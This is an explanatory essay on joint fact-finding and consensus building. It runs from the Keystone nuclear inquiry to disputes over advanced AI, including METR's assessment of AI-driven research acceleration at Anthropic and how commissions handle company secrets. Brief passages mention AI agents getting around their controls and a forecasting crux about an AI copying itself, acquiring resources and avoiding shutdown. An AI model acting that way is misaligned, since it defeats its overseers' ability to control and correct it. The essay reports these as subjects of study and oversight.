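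Next the members agree on the questions. A good question is one that an expert can answer in the time available and whose answer could change somebody's decision. Adler and colleagues describe a resort developer and a community group in conflict over the traffic from a new golf course. The developer thinks there have been enough studies, and the community wants more. Asking how much traffic would lead the town to refuse permission or widen a road would help them tell whether another study might matter. At this step, the party with the most technical staff may draft the list and leave out the awkward questions. Members with less expertise may not notice, since they often cannot say what they need to know. The omission becomes clear when the findings come out and people outside the group immediately ask about something the findings don't cover.

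The third step is to choose experts and methods. Each side can nominate people and strike out those it distrusts, or two experts from opposite camps can write a joint analysis. Before anyone sees a result, the parties should also agree on which data to use, how to do the calculations and what size of effect would count as important. In *A User's Guide to Effective Joint Fact Finding*, Adler (2014) has the facilitator or project manager prepare conflict-of-interest forms before the first meeting.

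A case in Northern Oxford County, Maine, shows why the forms are worthwhile. A local coalition was studying whether cancer was unusually common in an area with a large paper mill, and an expert's conflict of interest emerged midway through the work, when it was too late to pick someone else. People who feared the mill and people who depended on it for their living both needed to believe the answer, and they now had a reason to doubt it that was unrelated to the data. Three peer reviewers then disagreed, so outside review could not settle the matter either. Nine of the 10 members eventually signed. That is a respectable result after such a setback, but a group can avoid some of the trouble by deciding in advance what to do if its reviewers disagree. For example, it could ask them to write down together which assumption divides them.

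Fourth, the group sets rules for confidential data. A company might let a neutral analyst see its records and publish only totals, or let one technical adviser from each side read them under a confidentiality agreement. The rules need to cover who may see the data, what they may tell the other members, and what happens if the owner refuses. Without such rules, members end up having to take an insider's word for something, and the finding carries no weight with anyone who distrusts the insider. (Unpublished safety tests of AI models raise the same difficulty.)

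The fifth step is joint review. Everyone gets the draft results at the same time, the experts explain them in person, and the members ask which assumptions matter most. A party that dislikes the results may attack a method it approved months earlier. It may have a good reason, but the other members can ask why it did not raise the point before. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* notes that people with the same results may still disagree, because they have different values and read the data differently.

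Finally, the group records what remains in dispute and why. To be useful to a legislator, an entry has to explain whether members disagree about the data, the method or what matters, and what evidence might change their minds, rather than just note that experts differ. Members may be tempted to choose wording vague enough for everyone to sign. Readers can usually recognize such wording later because both sides quote it to support opposite conclusions.

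### A separate inquiry or part of a negotiation

Joint fact-finding can be a project of its own or one stage of a larger negotiation. A stand-alone inquiry suits parties who are too far apart to bargain, or who face no immediate decision but keep having the same argument about the facts. Parties concede a point of fact more easily when the other side won't soon use it to demand money. But nobody has to act on the findings of a stand-alone inquiry, so Adler wants it to have a political sponsor and a defined link to whoever will make the decision.

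Altamont Pass in California, where wind turbines kill golden eagles and other birds, shows the limits of fact-finding. A Scientific Review Committee worked on the disputed science. In *Joint Fact Finding and Stakeholder Consensus Building at the Altamont Wind Resource*, Bartlett judged that the committee did its job, but that the policy question of how to limit bird deaths while producing as much wind energy as possible remained largely unresolved. She expected the parties to need a different kind of consensus process when the wind companies replaced their old turbines.

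Fact-finding within a negotiation suits a fairly narrow question when a decision is due soon. CALFED, a joint state and federal program for managing water in California's Bay-Delta region, needed to know how much water farms could save. In 1998 it brought in five scientists, who worked with nine technical representatives of the stakeholders for two and a half days. That was too short for new research but long enough to review existing studies with people who knew their weak points. Using technical representatives was sensible because a farm group's own water engineer can follow the argument and then explain it to the farmers. Adler reports that the conservation panel developed a new method and a funding concept built on measurable objectives and regional incentives, which became the basis for $100 million in grants and loans. Adler does this kind of work for a living and may favor it, but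 the funding suggests that somebody used the findings.

When fact-finding is part of a negotiation, members know which findings will weaken their position later. It helps to finish the factual work before bargaining starts. The World Commission on Dams, for example, built its evidence base before writing recommendations.

### The Keystone nuclear inquiry, 2006–2007

By 2006, no US company had completed a new nuclear plant in more than a decade, but climate change had revived interest in building them. The Keystone Center, a Colorado nonprofit that runs policy dialogues, set up a stand-alone inquiry into what was known about the technology. Its 27 participants included utility executives, state regulators, consumer advocates and two former members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. Nine participants served on the steering committee that guided the inquiry,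 including Thomas Cochran, who directed the nuclear program at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and Paul Genoa of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The full group met from September 2006 through May 2007, with four plenary meetings and six workgroups, according to enewsusa's *Report Finds Agreements On Nuclear Power Issues* (2007).

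Most of the money for Keystone Center's *Nuclear Power Joint Fact-Finding* (2007) came from the nuclear industry. Nine of the 11 funders it lists were power companies, the reactor builder General Electric or the Nuclear Energy Institute. The group consulted a more mixed set of experts, including an executive of the French reactor company Areva and Arjun Makhijani, a longtime critic of nuclear power.

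Confidentiality rules let people talk freely, and participants gave their personal opinions instead of their organizations' positions. To endorse the final report, a participant had to "generally support" the findings as a package, and all 27 endorsed it. The drawback of having participants speak for themselves was that Genoa's signature did not commit NEI to anything, and Cochran's did not commit the Natural Resources Defense Council.

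The group wanted to estimate the levelized cost of power from a new US plant, which is the present value of everything an owner spends, from construction to dismantling, spread over the electricity the plant produces. Existing studies mostly relied on sellers' estimates, which often left out costs such as land, delays and interest. The group agreed that recent construction experience was a better guide. The United States had none, so the group used seven reactors recently finished in Japan and South Korea, which had cost an average of about $2,150 per kilowatt of capacity in 2002 dollars. Prices of steel, concrete and other inputs had since risen quickly, so the group adjusted the figure to $2,950 in 2007 dollars. It then built a low case and a high case.

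| Assumption or result | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost before interest, per kilowatt | $2,950 | $2,950 |
| Construction time | 5 years | 6 years |
| Further cost growth above inflation, per year | 0% | 3.3% |
| Construction cost including interest, per kilowatt | $3,600 | $4,000 |
| Return that shareholders require | 12% | 15% |
| Output as a share of the maximum | 90% | 75% |
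| Operating life | 40 years | 30 years |
| Levelized cost per kilowatt-hour | 8.3 cents | 11.1 cents |

The main finding was a range of 8 to 11 cents, well above many vendor and government estimates. The participants also worked out that full federal loan guarantees could lower the price to between 6 and 7.5 cents. They called this a change in price, not cost, because taxpayers would cover the difference. This is a small point, but two sides could easily have spent a year misunderstanding each other over it.

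The members could not agree on how fast nuclear power was likely to expand over the next 50 years. Some expected little growth or even a decline, while others thought the industry could contribute substantially to stabilizing carbon emissions. So they calculated what a contribution of a given size would require. To avoid a billion tons of carbon a year by the 2050s, the world would need 700 gigawatts of additional nuclear capacity, plus 370 gigawatts to replace reactors due to retire. That comes to about 21 large reactors a year. The industry had managed roughly that rate in its best decade, 1981 to 1990, and would have to return to it immediately and sustain it for 50 years. All the members could endorse this because it was arithmetic and didn't require them to agree on whether such growth was realistic.

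**Safety and security.** The participants agreed that US plants were safer than before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They did not agree on whether the safety culture was strong enough at every plant, or whether the NRC's commissioners had been consistently effective. The NRC calculates that the plants meet its safety goal, under which a plant may raise the cancer death risk of people living within 10 miles by no more than 0.1 percent. Some members accepted the calculation. The group recorded why others did not, which is more useful than reporting only that opinions were divided. Their reasons were that the quality of the data and models varied from plant to plant, and that people differed over whether the risk of very rare catastrophes can be quantified.

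Secrecy kept the group from establishing shared facts about protection against terrorism. The NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel was no longer public after September 11, 2001. Some participants had security clearances and had studied the protective measures, but they disagreed about whether the measures were adequate, and the other participants could not judge who was right. The whole group accepted that details such as the number and location of guards should stay classified.

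The members agreed that spent nuclear fuel should eventually go into a deep underground repository and that owners could store it safely in pools or dry casks until then. They agreed that reprocessing, which recovers plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, did not pay, because it would raise fuel costs from about 1.4 to 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. They also had little confidence in the government's schedule for its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But they chose not to answer the question people in Nevada cared about, which was whether Yucca Mountain was an acceptable site.

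The participants agreed that the main proliferation worry was theft or diversion of material from plants that enrich uranium or handle plutonium, and that international safeguards had critical shortcomings. The world's civilian stock of separated plutonium had reached 250 tons and was growing by 10 tons a year. They also thought critical elements of the Bush administration's Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, a plan for a new generation of reprocessing and reactors, were unlikely to succeed. The group had nine industry funders, so its willingness to publish this about a government program meant to help expand nuclear power is a good sign of independence.

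Keystone's facilitators later listed several faults, including that drafts tilted toward the people who had written them. A reader might worry about this in at least one part of the final report, where a footnote credits Cochran himself for the estimate of how many enrichment plants and waste repositories an expansion would need. His numbers may have been good, but an estimate from an outside expert or a pair of opposed authors would have been easier to trust.

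The participants also disagreed about whether to recommend policy. They mostly avoided doing so, but the proliferation findings include the statement that expanding nuclear power in ways that substantially spread weapons "is not acceptable". This is a value judgment among findings of fact, though one that few people would dispute. A group can avoid this kind of disagreement by deciding in its charter, before the first meeting, whether it will make recommendations.

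The published report gave every camp the same numbers to argue from, but each picked the findings it liked. NEI's *The Keystone Report on Nuclear Energy* (2007) opened with the improved safety of US plants, the economic benefit of climate policy and the safe options for used fuel. Reuters' headline was "Nuclear Power Can't Curb Global Warming". A commentator at Grist thought even the Reuters article overstated the case for nuclear power, and took the report as proof of how limited nuclear power's potential was.

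### Can a group negotiate facts?

The main objection to this process is that the parties bargain over facts instead of establishing what is true. If the industry wants the cost to be 6 cents and the environmentalists want 12, they may settle on 9 without learning anything about reactors. Trading is a good way to decide on actions, but a party that accepts a wrong cost figure in exchange for a better paragraph on waste makes the report worse.

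Defenders reply that the parties agree on the method before they see the results, much as medical researchers register the design of a trial in advance. Once the parties have agreed to average the costs of recently completed reactors, none of them can choose the result. This is a good reply when the parties did agree on the method first. The Keystone group did choose a general rule, that recent experience is the best guide, and the rule produced a number that most of the group's funders would probably not have picked.

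The Keystone group, though, made at least one decision about which data to use after seeing the numbers. It looked at Olkiluoto 3, a reactor under construction in Finland, which was then 18 months late and, by press accounts, as much as 60% over its contract price. The members left it out because its final cost was still uncertain. That was a reasonable ground, but they already knew the number was bad when they decided. If they had agreed at the start to use only completed plants, they would have excluded the Finnish reactor anyway, and nobody would have had reason to suspect the choice.

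The highest estimate for Olkiluoto was $3,750 per kilowatt, compared with the group's $2,950. By a rough calculation, adding Olkiluoto to the seven Asian reactors would have raised the final range by only about 0.2 cents, while using Olkiluoto alone would have given about 9.5 to 13 cents. The choice of what to count as relevant experience therefore mattered more than any negotiation over the average.

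The low case looks more like a bargain. It assumes that construction costs would stop rising faster than inflation, and the group admitted that this was "not based on any information we evaluated". Some vendors and utilities believed it was achievable and others did not. The group seems to have included the low case because some participants believed it, which is what critics of negotiated facts complain about. But the group disclosed the assumption, so a skeptical reader can discard the low case or substitute a different assumption. This disclosure seems to be a better safeguard than agreeing on the method in advance, which no group will manage completely. If the parties had simply split the difference, there would be no calculation for anyone to redo.

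Bargaining can also affect what a group leaves out, which is harder to detect. The Keystone participants did not compare the cost of nuclear power with that of wind, efficiency or coal with carbon capture, although a utility needs that comparison to choose what to build. They were open about the omission. They may have lacked time or foreseen that the comparison would split them. A convener can reduce this risk by asking decision-makers, such as state utility regulators, to add questions that the group may not drop.

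Parties can agree on a figure in good faith and still be wrong. The first reactors that a US utility both started and finished after the Keystone report were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion for about 2,200 megawatts, or over $13,000 per kilowatt. Even after adjusting for inflation, this is more than twice the high estimate that all 27 participants had endorsed, including some of the industry's best-known critics. There is no sign that the error came from bargaining. The participants had assumed that American builders would do about as well as Japanese and Korean ones, but the troubled project in Finland turned out to be a better predictor of US costs.

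## Establishing shared facts about advanced AI

The Keystone participants could look up what seven finished reactors had cost, whereas a commission on advanced AI would have less to look up. Its members could measure some of what they dispute, but a few companies hold much of the evidence, and other disputes are about things that have not happened yet. Before hiring experts, members can save a lot of work by sorting the disputes according to what could settle them.

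### What could settle each dispute

Anyone who can use AI models can already settle disputes about their performance on defined tests. One current dispute is whether AI has recently been improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A member who doubts this can redo the calculation with other curves.

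A test becomes less informative once models can do nearly everything in it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of a human expert's work) that the model completes about half the time. In early 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure. Before a commission relies on a test, it should check that the test can still distinguish between strong models.

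Other disputes, such as how much AI speeds up research inside a laboratory and how often its AI agents get around their controls, can't be settled without the company's own data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. Only someone who can read Anthropic's code can check his assumptions.

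Forecasts are a different problem, because the evidence does not exist yet. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Less than two months later, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was "much too conservative". More research in January might not have helped her much. A commission can have each member write down a forecast and a date, so that everyone can see later who was wrong. It can also agree in advance on what to do if a measurement passes a chosen level.

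Finally, some claims that sound factual contain a value judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were "low". Anyone who calls the risk low has both estimated a probability and decided how much risk is tolerable. A facilitator can separate the two by asking each member how probable a catastrophe is, and then at what probability they would stop the release.

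### Two international assessments

Governments already have two bodies that assemble evidence on AI. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which began with the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and published its second edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The panel gave only technical feedback, according to Bengio (2026), and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

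The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, according to Minkara's account for the UN's Washington office. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

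| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Joint fact-finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the questions? | Governments set the subject; the chair and writers choose within it | The General Assembly set the subject; the members choose within it | The opposed parties, together |
| Who writes? | Independent experts under the chair | The 40 members | Experts whom the parties chose |
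| Who may dissent? | Government nominees may comment, but the writers decide | Members may argue among themselves; governments do not vote on the text | Any party, and the group records its reasons |
| Who must use the result? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless a decision-maker has promised to |

Both bodies do expert assessment rather than joint fact-finding by opposed parties. The experts may disagree a good deal, but OpenAI, the state attorneys general and the unions did not choose the questions and have no reason to feel bound by the answers. The United States and Paraguay voted against the UN panel's appointment, while 117 countries voted in favor, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the government with the most power over them has formally opposed the panel.

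A commission should still start from the Safety Report. Its members could mark the findings they dispute, probably a short list, and spend their money on those. They should not count agreement between the two bodies as independent confirmation, since Bengio leads one and co-leads the other.

### Skeptics and worriers look for their disagreement

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried something closer to joint fact-finding. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

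Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each. They read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for *cruxes*, meaning here questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about the risk by 2100. Neither group moved much toward the other. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse of civilization by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%.

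One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates of how they would react, learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap on average. So most of the disagreement was about something that nobody expected to observe by 2030.

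The two groups' forecasts were closer when they considered the next thousand years and counted a very large fall in population or well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics' median chance of such severe harm from AI was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Each group could also summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics also gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes.

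The forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet, and the question about METR stays open until 2030. The same institute's 2022 tournament gives some indirect evidence. Superforecasters there gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. This is evidence against the skeptics' view of how soon AI will surpass people, but it is much weaker evidence on the other three disagreements. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions, people who had done well on them did not hold noticeably different views about extinction.

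This was a good experiment, but a commission could not simply copy it. The participants spoke only for themselves and had no decision to make, so they could leave the gap between their estimates unresolved. A commission would have to ask which policies make sense under both the 0.12% and 20% estimates.

### The joint essay of 2025

Two widely read pieces from April 2025 differ on how quickly AI will change the world. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two years and machines far more capable than people soon follow. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. That November, members of both teams published a joint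 essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*.

Much of their agreement depended on whether "strong AGI" exists, meaning roughly an AI as capable as people across the board. Both teams thought that AI will behave like a normal technology until then, but that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, and accepted that it might still fail at mundane tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend.

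Both teams therefore wanted developers to be more transparent and to accept audits, and governments to employ people who can follow what the industry is doing. They opposed giving AI control of critical systems. They also thought it would be bad if a company secretly went through an "intelligence explosion", with AI rapidly improving AI, and that governments should watch for one.

They did not settle when strong AGI will arrive, or how fast the world would change once AI could do AI research. Recent evidence favors the *AI 2027* side on research speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that faster research does not make institutions such as hospitals reorganize any sooner.

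The essay is in one respect a better model for a commission than the forecasting experiment, because it presents measures its authors could support without first agreeing on a date. But one of those measures, watching for a secret acceleration, requires someone to look inside the companies.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

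METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked nor was able to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI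 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is sensible because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

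METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of the case for its conclusions. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it disclosed both.

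The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows why an outside reader is useful. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, by Brinsa's account, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the threshold was. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already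 crossed it. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report or the missing material, and the basis for each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Anthropic refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, where White (2026) wrote for the company that "we are not able to provide" the material because it was so sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The phrase "not able" presents a value judgment as a fact, because Anthropic could send the file but thinks the drawbacks are too great. White does go on to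 call the decision a trade-off. Also on December 4, Byrne (2026), in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

### Ways to handle company secrets

A commission that included Anthropic's critics and competitors would face the same refusal. It would have several ways to work with evidence it cannot publish, each with a weakness.

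A deliberative group could appoint a *trusted reader*, who sees everything and tells the members what it implies. METR has played this role several times and has not simply approved what it read. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

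The weakness is that everyone else has to take the reader's word, and the reader needs the company's goodwill to be let in again. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. During the Anthropic assessment, the company offered a job to a member of METR's team. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work, but a union official learning of this might not be reassured. A commission could appoint two readers, one from each side's list, and have the company accept both for the commission's whole term. If Anthropic agreed to Byrne's request, his committee would become a reader that voters could remove, though its members would probably need technical help to understand the material.

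In a *data room*, technical advisers from each side read the records under a confidentiality agreement and take no copies. The members then rely on several people with different loyalties, which is better than relying on one. But the company chooses what to put in the room, and small groups may have no one qualified to send. A data room also protects a million customer records, which no adviser could memorize, better than it protects a two-sentence training method, which an adviser may well remember. Anthropic has said it fears spreading knowledge that would speed up its competitors, so it would have good reason to keep OpenAI's adviser out.

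*Agreed summaries* avoid this because the members see only a text that the company has cleared. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. These terms are evidently workable, since four competitors accepted them. But a company can clear the reassuring evidence and hold back the rest, so a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. METR's right to say where a redaction mattered partly remedies this, and a commission should insist on at least that. It could also ask for a number with a range wherever the company will not release the underlying data.

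The commission could instead pay for independent tests, which would require no secrets. Every member could watch the tests and rerun them. But outsiders can usually test only the models that a company has released. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only public models could still make a case that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models ruled this out. Tests of a model also give only indirect evidence about how fast the people using it are working.

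A commission on AI research speed would probably do best with two readers and an agreed summary, with independent tests to check both. Its members would also need to agree, before anyone asks for a file, on how to respond if a company refuses. They could, for example, publish each refusal and plan for the more worrying end of the reader's range until the company shows them otherwise. For Anthropic, that would mean assuming that research moves at three times its old pace. A company whose real figure was lower would then have a reason to open its records, unless it wanted to impress investors by appearing fast.

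## Turning shared facts into agreed actions

A commission whose members accept the same facts still has to decide what to do about them. A developer and a union can agree on how fast AI research is moving and still want different laws. Before bargaining, the members need to settle how they will make offers, who will write the draft and what will count as agreement.

Many groups default to motions and votes. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building*, which accompanies the 1999 handbook, describes an imaginary community meeting that does this and ends in a 55 to 45 percent vote after many people have gone home. A narrow majority is of little use to a commission, because the losing side can still sue, lobby or refuse to cooperate. In the guide's alternative, the facilitator asks whether anyone can't live with the latest proposal. Anyone who objects must then suggest a change that fixes the problem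 and still meets the other members' interests.

### Ground rules

Members adopt ground rules at their first meeting, usually based on a draft in the conflict assessment. The rules cover members' rights and duties, behavior in meetings, contact with the press, the test for consensus, and how to handle disagreements. In the guide's procedure, every participant signs the rules and each organization with a seat gets a copy, so leaders who have read them can't easily complain later that they didn't know how the group would decide.

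A commission on the FRONTIER Act would need to be especially careful about litigation. A company will not offer a concession if an attorney general on the commission might quote it in a complaint. The members can promise to keep offers out of court, but they need legal advice on how far that promise holds, especially where open-meeting laws apply to the officials taking part. Another common rule is that the agreement sets no precedent, which makes it easier to bring in reluctant groups. That promise would be weak in AI policy because other states and countries can copy the text regardless of what its signatories intended.

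The US Education Department has recently used such rules. The law requires it to negotiate most of its student-aid regulations, so it still uses a procedure that other agencies have largely dropped. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a typical committee has 12 to 15 negotiators and meets for three sessions of three days each. Every agreement is tentative until the members vote on the whole text at the end.

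At a September 2025 session transcribed by the U.S. Department of Education (2025), the facilitator told negotiators that they would not reopen an issue once they had checked it for consensus. This saves time, but it makes trading across issues harder. Once the clause on audits is closed, a member can no longer offer a concession on it in return for one on publication. A commission with more than nine days could mark clauses as provisionally settled and reopen them only as part of a trade.

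### From demands to options

The facilitator next tries to find the reason behind each demand. Suppose the developer from the earlier example refuses to have audit findings published immediately because rivals would learn its methods and attackers would learn about flaws before it could fix them. The coalition demands immediate publication because it fears that the company will withhold an alarming result and release the model anyway. These reasons leave room for a compromise. An auditor could see everything and tell a regulator immediately, while the public waits a few months for the findings.

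The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization advises mediators in natural-resource disputes to help people question the assumptions behind how they frame a conflict. This doesn't always reveal room for negotiation. Access Now, for example, wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance because it thought such surveillance was wrong, and further questioning would probably have produced the same answer.

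Side meetings can help with this stage, though they tend to grow. In December 2025, an Education Department committee was considering several rival proposals, and one participant, Jeff Andrade, wanted a smaller meeting "to identify interests at a more granular level" (U.S. Department of Education transcript, 2025). Other members promptly asked to include governors and students. Their request was reasonable, because a side meeting may settle something that affects people who weren't there.

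Members then propose options without criticizing them, and proposing an idea does not count as supporting it. The Public Policy Research Institute and Consensus Building Institute's *Best Practices for Deliberating and Deciding* (2003) suggests breaking a big issue into parts, looking at what others have tried, and having a trusted intermediary collect ideas from each party in private and present them anonymously. Its checklist also covers whether negotiators have their own organization's permission to brainstorm. A lobbyist whose board has approved only one position takes a personal risk by brainstorming, so the facilitator may need to call the board first.

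"What if" questions are especially useful when the facilitator asks them in confidence. The developer might tell a facilitator that it would open its training records to auditors if publication were delayed by six months. It would be foolish to tell the coalition this directly, because the coalition could accept the offer on the records and keep arguing about the delay.

### The single negotiating text

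If each side brings its own draft, members spend their time defending one and attacking the other. Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes* popularized an alternative, in which a neutral facilitator keeps the only draft. The facilitator asks each member how to improve it, revises it and repeats the process until nobody can suggest a change that helps one member without harming another too much. Members don't need to know who asked for each change. A group can also revise the draft together in a meeting, but then some members will resist a good change because they saw who proposed it.

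Whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence, because the others mostly react to it. In the U.S. Department of Education's negotiations, the department is one of the parties and also rewrites the text between sessions. In talks in mid-2025 on forgiving the student debt of public-service workers, it reports making 15 substantive changes in response to the committee. Even with those changes, the other negotiators were still amending the department's idea of the rule. An agency that must sign the final regulation can hardly let someone else draft it, but a private commission could have its facilitator or a pair of opponents write the first draft.

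### A package on audits and publication

The invented dispute shows what the draft should aim for. The strict law has two parts. Full audit access leaves the developer 30 worse off and the coalition 60 better off. Immediate publication of the findings leaves the developer 50 worse off and the coalition 40 better off. With neither, the developer is at 100 and the coalition at 0. If both sides put the chance of the strict law at 0.5, the developer can expect 60 without a deal and the coalition 50.

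Halving both measures, the obvious compromise, gives neither side a reason to sign. Auditors would see half the records, and the company would publish half the findings at once. If half a measure has half the effect, the developer gets 100 − 15 − 25 = 60 and the coalition gets 30 + 20 = 50, which is what each expects without a deal.

| Terms | Developer | Coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement, strict law at 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
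| Half the audits, half the publication | 60 | 50 |
| Immediate publication, no audits | 50 | 40 |
| Full audits, delayed publication | 70 | 60 |

Full audits with delayed publication leave both sides 10 points better off, even if the delay makes publication worthless to the coalition. This works because the developer worries more about publication than about audits, while the coalition values audits more than publication.

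To find this trade, each side has to reveal its priorities, which is risky. The developer might pretend that audits are its main concern, hoping to win large concessions for accepting them. The coalition could believe this and offer to drop audits in return for immediate publication, which is the worst option in the table for both sides. A facilitator who has heard both sides privately can spot this mistake before they make it.

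The two sides can still disagree over the terms of a package. The developer could push to limit the audits to five-sixths of the records, which would give it 75 and the coalition 50. The coalition could instead demand full audits plus a fifth of the findings immediately, which would give it 68 and the developer 60. Any deal between these two is better for both sides than no deal, but the method has no formula for choosing the fair one. According to the guide, experienced mediators disagree about how often such gains exist. The pessimists point out that the parties sometimes have nothing to trade, or that one is strong enough to demand what it wants and walk away.

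### A bet on a capability threshold

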